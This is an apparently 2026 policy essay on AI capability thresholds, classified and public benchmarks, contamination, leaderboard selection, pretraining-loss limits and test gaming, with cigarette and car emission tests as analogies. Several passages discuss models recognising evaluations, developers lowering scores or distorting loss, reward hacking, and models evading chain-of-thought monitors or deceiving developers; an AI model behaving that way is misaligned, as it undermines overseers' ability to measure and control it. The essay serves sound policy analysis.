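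The institute's researchers also want the test to cover more than hacking, because a purely cyber test would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. O'Brien adds that companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so a review tied to release could miss them.

The reported exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is another large gap. A company can withdraw a closed model from its servers if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall copies of an open one. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed model with the same abilities. The exclusion is not based on what a model can do, though it makes sense as a way to avoid burdening open developers.

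In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body equipped to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do technical work for the government in secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

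Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order does not explain who qualifies and early access to a powerful model could be very valuable.

The proposal would probably improve the test without revealing the questions. The centers could find impossible tasks, repeat doubtful results and tell the NSA when its threshold no longer made sense. But they are more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors them and the NSA belongs to that department. Developers would still not know the threshold. Publishing the kinds of task, the number of attempts and how refusals are treated would give them more notice and probably reveal little that a foreign intelligence service could use.

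A secret threshold does less harm if little depends on it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should be only a first screen, followed by fuller evaluations and checks on changes made after training. If a covered designation led only to further review, a mistake would waste some of a company's time, but it would do much more harm if the government could stop the release.

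### The June withdrawal

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could remove a model from the market by other means. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this authority to control access to a model.

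According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision as arbitrary because it did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold. The classified benchmarks were not due until August, so they could hardly have been the basis for the decision. The department first restored Mythos 5 to an undisclosed group of trusted partners, then lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, returned on July 1.

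Earlier, on June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and released the model widely on July 9 after the administration gave its approval.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, a requirement that firms get permission before they act, although no single step does. In Conner's account, the government's request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reached the same conclusion about licensing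 while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the "de facto licensing regime" would be far more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

The administration can cite the order's wording as evidence that the scheme is voluntary, and no published rule obliges a company to submit a model. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But the wording limits only what the order authorizes, and it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using a different law. A company deciding whether to refuse a review has to consider that power too, even if nobody mentions it. The clearest evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a company that declined a review, released a highly capable model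 and suffered no consequences.

The June episode shows that a threshold protects firms only if it limits what officials may do about models below it. Even if the NSA had published its questions and score in advance, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the jailbreak report. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would help a company whether the test was public or classified.

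### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by December 31 each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor, and that there is no penalty for missing the date.

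Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. A Chinese financial news brief, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026), reports that a roadmap for technical safety controls, covering areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, is due by the end of December. Including biosecurity would take the accord beyond the executive order, whose classified test covers only cyber capabilities.

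The commitments in that summary concern how a company supervises its models. They include no benchmark, score or capability threshold to determine which abilities should require which controls. The January standards could fill this gap by naming a test, describing a capability or referring to the NSA's threshold, but that threshold is classified, so an auditor without clearance could not check a company against it.

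The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are issued, an auditor can check a company's controls only against the company's own promises or criteria the two agree on. If the final standards let the companies set their own thresholds, the auditors will be in much the same position as those in Illinois, who cannot reject a threshold for being too high.

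## What happens when the tested firm knows the test

The NSA's secrecy stops companies and outside critics from checking its threshold. That secrecy is reasonable only if developers would otherwise make a published test unreliable. Regulators have long relied on published tests for cigarettes and cars, and in both industries the official results drifted far from results in actual use.

### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

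EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. The directive that sets these limits also names the test, a group of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the test, a machine takes one 35-millilitre puff from the cigarette each minute, as *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* describes.

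Many cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute the smoke, so the testing machine collects less tar. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official tar reading by adding holes, without lowering the smoker's dose nearly as much.

"Intense" test methods block the holes and make the machine puff harder. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 brands with a Canadian method of this kind. The tar readings were 2 to 26 times higher than those manufacturers had reported under the ISO method, and all but one brand exceeded the legal limits. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) gives results from a similar World Health Organization (WHO) method for filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands, including these:

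| Brand | Tar, ISO method | Tar, WHO method |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
| Karelia S crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Boston White | 10 mg | 21 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

Karelia S crème officially has less than a third of the tar of the two 10-milligram brands, but it produced more than either under the WHO method, so the ISO test did not reliably rank the brands. The intense methods seem closer to real smoking. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO* recorded how Marlboro smokers puffed over 36 hours and set a machine to copy them, which could produce at least double the ISO readings.

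A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to take the offending cigarettes off the market. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarizes its February 2022 ruling. The court upheld the directive, which requires the ISO method and mentions no other. It declined to judge the directive's validity by the studies offered as evidence that the test had failed, because they appeared after the EU adopted the directive in 2014.

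Under the ruling, the ISO texts bound manufacturers, who had access to them, but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. If they did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would need a method suited to measuring what a cigarette emits when people smoke it as intended. The Rotterdam court used such a method in November 2022 and found "strong indications" that cigarettes on sale broke the limits, as DutchNews.nl (2022) reported. Cigarettes that passed the named test thus probably failed a standard that described what the test was meant to measure.

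On appeal, the case went back to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in April 2026 that the foundation could not rely on another method because it did have access to the ISO texts (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The court also required the EU to make such texts available free of charge.

A defender of the ISO method could reply that a limit should be judged together with the test it was set for. Ten milligrams may be a sensible limit for a machine that smokes gently, and a legislature that changed the machine but kept the limit would outlaw almost every brand. This is a fair point, and legislators who replaced one AI benchmark with another but kept the old cut-off could make the same mistake. But the point doesn't justify using a test that makes one brand look much milder than another when it is not. RIVM wants the law to name the WHO method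 instead, and says the tobacco industry largely influenced the committee that wrote the ISO one.

### Cars tuned for the laboratory

Until 2017 the EU measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which a car follows a fixed driving pattern on rollers. It introduced mandatory emission targets in 2009. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019), a study from the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with fuel data from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Road emissions exceeded the official ones by about 8 percent for cars of 2001 and 39 percent for cars of 2017. Official emissions fell by 30 percent over that period, but estimated road emissions fell by only 10 percent.

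The rollers have to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, and manufacturers supplied resistance values lower than those independent laboratories measured. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these values explain more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure explain more than half. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers prepared each new model for the test.

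Much of this was legal. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) described manufacturers as apparently using "permitted flexibilities" and said it did not mean to incriminate them. The software that some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, exposed in 2015, was a separate matter.

A new test cycle began replacing the old one in 2017 and made the gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions much smaller, but the gap soon began to widen again. Using data from German drivers, ICCT (2024) estimated it at 14.1 percent for 2022, compared with 37 percent for 2017 cars under the old cycle. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports that this was an 80 percent rise in five years, which implies a starting point of about 8 percent. The new test also assumes that owners of plug-in hybrids drive on electricity far more than they do. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* estimates that these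 cars emitted about five times their official value in 2023.

In both industries, firms could change the reading more than they changed the harm. Publishing a test does little damage where firms can't do this, as with a choking test for toys. For AI, the damage therefore depends on how much a developer can change a model's score without changing its ability.

### Test questions in the training data

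What happens depends partly on whether the model has seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can occur. While gathering text from the web, a developer may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The fine-tuning data may contain similar questions. The developer may also deliberately train the model on the test to raise its score, which is the only one of the four that requires bad intent.

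Searches of public training data show how easily benchmark questions get into it by accident. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) looked for benchmark questions in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training models, and classed 27.7 percent of MMLU and 16.2 percent of MMLU-Pro as contaminated. Most leading developers do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot run the same search.

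They can look for traces in the model instead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only their initial training, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also reproduced 35 percent of the main GPQA set.

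The researchers recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The recalculated score understates ERNIE's ability, because it could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The comparison still shows that developers can largely avoid contamination, and that a regulator comparing published scores would have picked the wrong leader.

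The same study also made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8 percent of the time on the originals and 68.0 percent on the changed versions, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of the drop may be because the new versions were harder. Another benchmark gave a stronger sign of familiarity with the test. On 9 of its 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated marking rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic judge and one attempt per task.

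*Test of Time* (2025) notes that studies using reworded or newly generated versions of benchmark questions consistently found lower scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so those 31 are worth about six percentage points, enough to decide whether a model falls above or below a cut-off.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) observes that overlap with training data does not help every model equally, and that inflated scores need not change a ranking. But a legal threshold usually depends on the score itself. If every model gained eight points, the ranking would stay the same and several models could cross the threshold.

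### Choosing which score to show

A developer can also raise its published score without training on anything, by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site had let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

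If all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring version would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

Companies also received data from the votes and could train on it. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, and the model's win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for instance to three per company at a time.

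### Scoring high and scoring low

All of this AI evidence concerns developers who benefit from a high score. They have the same incentive under a rule that requires a pass, such as China's refusal tests.

A threshold for dangerous capabilities reverses the incentive, because a high score brings duties. Contamination then matters less to the public, since memorized answers push a model over the threshold and produce a false alarm. The worrying result is a score that is too low, which a developer could get through weak elicitation or by training the model to fail the listed questions. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

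There is much less evidence that AI developers lower scores to escape duties. They have had little reason to, because the EU and the American states set their main triggers by training compute and revenue. Under safety frameworks that are largely their own, developers have sometimes scored models in ways that raise the results, as OpenAI did when it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes. They might be less willing to do so if a regulator's fines depended on the result.

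The best evidence for the incentive to score low comes from cigarette and car makers. Like a developer facing a capability threshold, they wanted low readings on something harmful, and they got them for years. Lowering an AI score is probably cheaper than redesigning an engine, because the developer may only have to try less hard on the test. But a developer might also lower its score honestly by removing dangerous virology from the training data, which would make the model safer.

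### Protecting a test that everyone knows

One reply from supporters of named tests is to change the questions regularly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to fill in missing parts of test questions that they should not have been able to work out from the rest. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on those of existing benchmarks. But models may already have seen the content of new questions if someone wrote them from old material. Each new set may also be slightly harder or easier than the last, so the regulator has to adjust the cut-off.

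Another response is to keep the questions private, as *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does, though this makes results somewhat harder to reproduce. Contamination cannot be undone, so a regulator would have to withhold the questions from the start.

A regulator could also forbid training on the test, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU. The ban would deter deliberate cheating and give developers a reason to filter their data. Because the training data of leading models are secret, the ban would be hard to enforce against them unless the regulator could examine the base model and check whether it recites test questions, as the ERNIE researchers did. That method detects only exact copies, so a developer could evade it by training on paraphrases.

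The regulator can also run the test itself. American fuel economy rules require independent bodies to test production cars at random, according to ICCT (2016). Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, which reprints an ICCT press release, reports that the gap between tested and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the United States than in Europe. Retesting works well against weak elicitation and selective reporting. It would not have corrected the misleading cigarette results, because any honest laboratory that followed the ISO method would have left the filter's ventilation holes open and got the same low reading.

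That kind of failure shows up only when somebody compares test results with real-world use. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record their fuel consumption, and the European Commission uses the data to check that the official test stays representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The data showed road emissions 23.7 percent above the official figure for petrol cars registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. AI regulators could do something similar for common harms such as fraud. But they cannot wait for enough biological attacks to check whether a virology test was accurate, so they would need laboratory trials like the one with 153 novices.

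### When the firm picks the test

An open capability definition has the same problems if the developer chooses the tests, as developers usually do under the EU Code and the state laws. Suppose a model's average score across ten reasonable tests is exactly at the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5 points between tests. A developer that reported only the lowest result would on average appear about 8 points below the threshold, without cheating on any test. The Code would require the developer to report all the results that matter, but the developer is the first to decide which ones matter.

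The car figures suggest that this danger is at least as serious as that of a known test. Everyone knew the driving cycle, but the larger identified parts of the gap came from the resistance values and laboratory tolerances, which the law left to the manufacturers. A developer that chooses its own questions, prompts and number of attempts has far more freedom than a carmaker had.

Gaming is also harder to expose when each firm chooses its own test. RIVM could show how misleading the ISO cigarette readings were because the method was public and the cigarettes were in the shops, so anyone with a smoking machine could repeat the comparison. If each tobacco company had chosen its own machine, there would have been no common reading to criticize.

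The great advantage of an open definition is that it can be corrected more quickly. Dutch campaigners have spent eight years trying to get regulators to apply a better method than the one in the directive, whereas an AI Office official who finds a developer's test inadequate can ask for another under the current Code. A named test that only a legislature can replace may therefore end up as bad as a test the firm picks for itself. For a threshold that triggers duties, a test the regulator can replace and rerun seems better than either.

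The two approaches can also work together. A developer could run a named test, so that outsiders can compare its result with its rivals', while an assessor it did not choose runs further tests under the capability definition. A low score on the public questions would then help the developer little unless the model also scored low when the assessor prompted it with questions it had never seen.

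## Pretraining loss as a common limit: the dispute of late 2026

Cigarette and car makers changed official test readings without changing the harm much, and AI developers can do something similar with a set of test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing a shared limit on how well a model predicts text, a measure that has no questions to learn. Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this was an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

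Both aim to pace AI development, which means slowing it deliberately until safety work catches up. A lab that reached the limit would have to stop making stronger models, whereas most thresholds in the EU Act and company frameworks only require it to test or protect the models it has.

### How loss works

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. During reinforcement learning it earns rewards for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Pretraining loss measures the model between the two. Researchers run it on text that they kept out of training, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is the logarithm of perplexity.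 For a passage of three tokens:

- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.693 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.924, and its perplexity is 2.52.
- Model B gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.693, and its perplexity is 2.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction and better compression, because a program that can predict most of a text needs to store only the parts it fails to predict. Pachocki regards this ability as the source of most of what modern AI can do.

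### The proposed limit

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

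In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the figures and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which capabilities. At the faster rate, a lab at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would have taken nearly a year and a half to reach even 0.70.

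He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that OpenAI staff soon explained that this was not yet a specific proposal.

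The case for a single number is stronger than the short lives of the EU's six proposed benchmarks may suggest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, lists Pachocki's reasons for using pretraining loss. Loss summarizes broad ability in one figure and does not saturate as readily as a benchmark. It can give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and a lab can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. A virology test, by contrast, covers only virology and needs a finished model.

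Firms also have less to negotiate when the limit is a single number. With a basket of tests, they have to agree on the tests, the weights and the elicitation for each, and a firm that dislikes the result can dispute any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had reached a similar view for its own purposes, insisting on loss and perplexity over task-based benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

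Pachocki also named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) recount in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Labs' figures are hard to compare, a loss does not correspond to any test that a lab could act on, the measure misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Because of the second difficulty, a lab that stopped at 0.70 could not justify that number by saying what a model at 0.70 could do. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by this, because they think there is already enough reason to slow down.

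### The same loss, different abilities

Kaplan's main objection concerns progress after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Compared with GPT-4o, the larger GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher, while o3 had almost the same loss and scored 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also improved without a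 change in loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with a loss of 0.279.

Loss therefore gives, in Kaplan's words, "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A very low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss does not show that it is weak. Loss is thus better for selecting models for closer review than for clearing the rest, but a limit that lets a lab continue above 0.70 uses it to clear them.

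Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and probably nothing else that OpenAI released until 2026, even though its models improved enormously in that time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would allow. The study covered 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date.

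At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 percent as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading labs, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that better than nothing and possibly the right amount.

The formula fits the 19 models well, and the result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. But it may not apply to closed models under a limit. The developers in this sample were free to improve pretraining, so they divided their effort between that and later training. Labs that could no longer reduce their loss would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than it did here. Ivanov also leaves aside whether labs could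 make their losses look higher than they are.

### Making the number worse on purpose

Kaplan thinks labs could deliberately raise their pretraining loss with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, he says a lab could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and a poor loss does not hurt sales because customers never use the raw pretrained model. To get a low score on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors would find the lie easier to detect than a raised loss.

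That contrast is slightly overstated, because a lab can also test the finished model half-heartedly for a regulator and thoroughly for its customers. But loss is easy to distort in principle. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so its loss is infinite, although it could be as capable as any other model.

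A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only about 1 in 3,000 to one harmless kind of token that makes up 1 percent of the test text. Each of those tokens would have a loss of about 8, and the average would rise to about 0.77, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases. Changes that a lab might make for good reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge because they also alter the loss. Davidmanheim still thinks that the loss of a pretrained model is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a lab sabotages it deliberately. Such sabotage would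 at least leave traces in the code, whereas a tester who does not try very hard may leave none.

### Would a limit make models more dangerous?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. He considers this less safe, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what its developers wanted.

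He offers some early evidence from four Claude models that went through later training together. The models with stronger pretraining did better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The comparison is also indirect, because it shows what happens when pretraining improves, whereas the objection concerns a lab that keeps pretraining fixed and increases reinforcement learning. A direct test would train several models from the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

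Stronger pretraining has its own danger, which is one of Pachocki's reasons for limiting it. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a chain-of-thought monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found this, and that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither lab has shown which danger grows faster, so this objection is the least settled of the three.

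Another risk is that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken, or once a rival had stolen the methods. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but would prefer it to also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

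### A basket instead of a number

On November 30, before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric". The complaint applies to many critics of single measures, who list what a measure misses but don't specify a limit that firms could agree to stop at.

Kaplan's reply partly answers it. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a combined capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Labs would also test whether their models can evade monitoring, and track how far AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Independent evaluators based inside the labs would check the results, including those for unreleased models. After training a new frontier model, a lab would wait a set number of days before using it for research into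 more capable AI.

He also agrees with Pachocki that pretraining loss now reflects ability much better than training compute does. On the same day, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

The basket covers far more of what matters, but it brings back the negotiations that a single number avoids. Someone has to set a cut-off for each measure and decide what happens when a lab passes one but not another. The capability index is the only part of the basket that yields a general score, and the version Kaplan used has its own problem.

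According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as released to the public. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 had given the earlier Mythos 5 a score of 159.46. Kaplan's figures in December gave 169.9 to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 on both scales. Anthropic had presumably changed the benchmarks or the settings, as it can with an internal tool.

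### Putting rivals on one scale

The labs' losses are even less comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the gap does not show which model predicts better, because each lab tests on its own text and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 12 on the same line of code. If one lab's software splits the line into 15 tokens and the other's into 40, the losses per token are 0.8 and 0.3. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a naive common limit would make its models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

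Letting each lab set a limit on its own scale does not solve the problem. A rule might bar each lab from training a model with a loss more than 0.03 below that of its best released model. OpenAI's November model, at 0.732, would only just comply. Anthropic could go down to 0.207, well below the 0.225 of its best internal model. A drop of 0.03 is 4 percent of OpenAI's loss and 13 percent of Anthropic's, and no one knows which lab's drop would bring the larger gain in ability.

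Loss can guide research very well within one company, because the text and the tokens stay roughly the same from one model to the next and nobody gains by distorting the figure. Once several firms must obey the same limit, they need a common text and a common unit, such as loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the text fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, since a lab that wanted a high loss could train its model to do badly on that text alone.

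Whoever holds the text would also need access to each lab's raw pretrained models, which companies guard closely. Pachocki notes that publishing even the loss figures had a downside, because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Neither of OpenAI's essays on limits names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having evaluators inside their companies. Evaluators with access to the models could run both labs' pretrained models on the same text and their finished models on the same benchmarks, with the same settings. The labs could then use Pachocki's measure and Kaplan's together, and each measure would cover part of what the other misses. Other developers would have to take part, and Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its figures too.

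## Whether assessors agree that a threshold has been crossed

Evaluators who run two labs' models on the same benchmark at least get scores they can compare. But most safety frameworks describe their thresholds in words, so two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed one. In California, such a disagreement can have legal consequences because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

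### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in that framework to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that some of the safeguards were missing and that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53.

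The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI lacked safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The allegation did not concern misuse by customers. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, monitored conversations, and could require frequent users of risky functions to verify their identity.

OpenAI had addressed this point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published when it released the model. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers might think it required these safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked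 this autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply.

Critics rejected the explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

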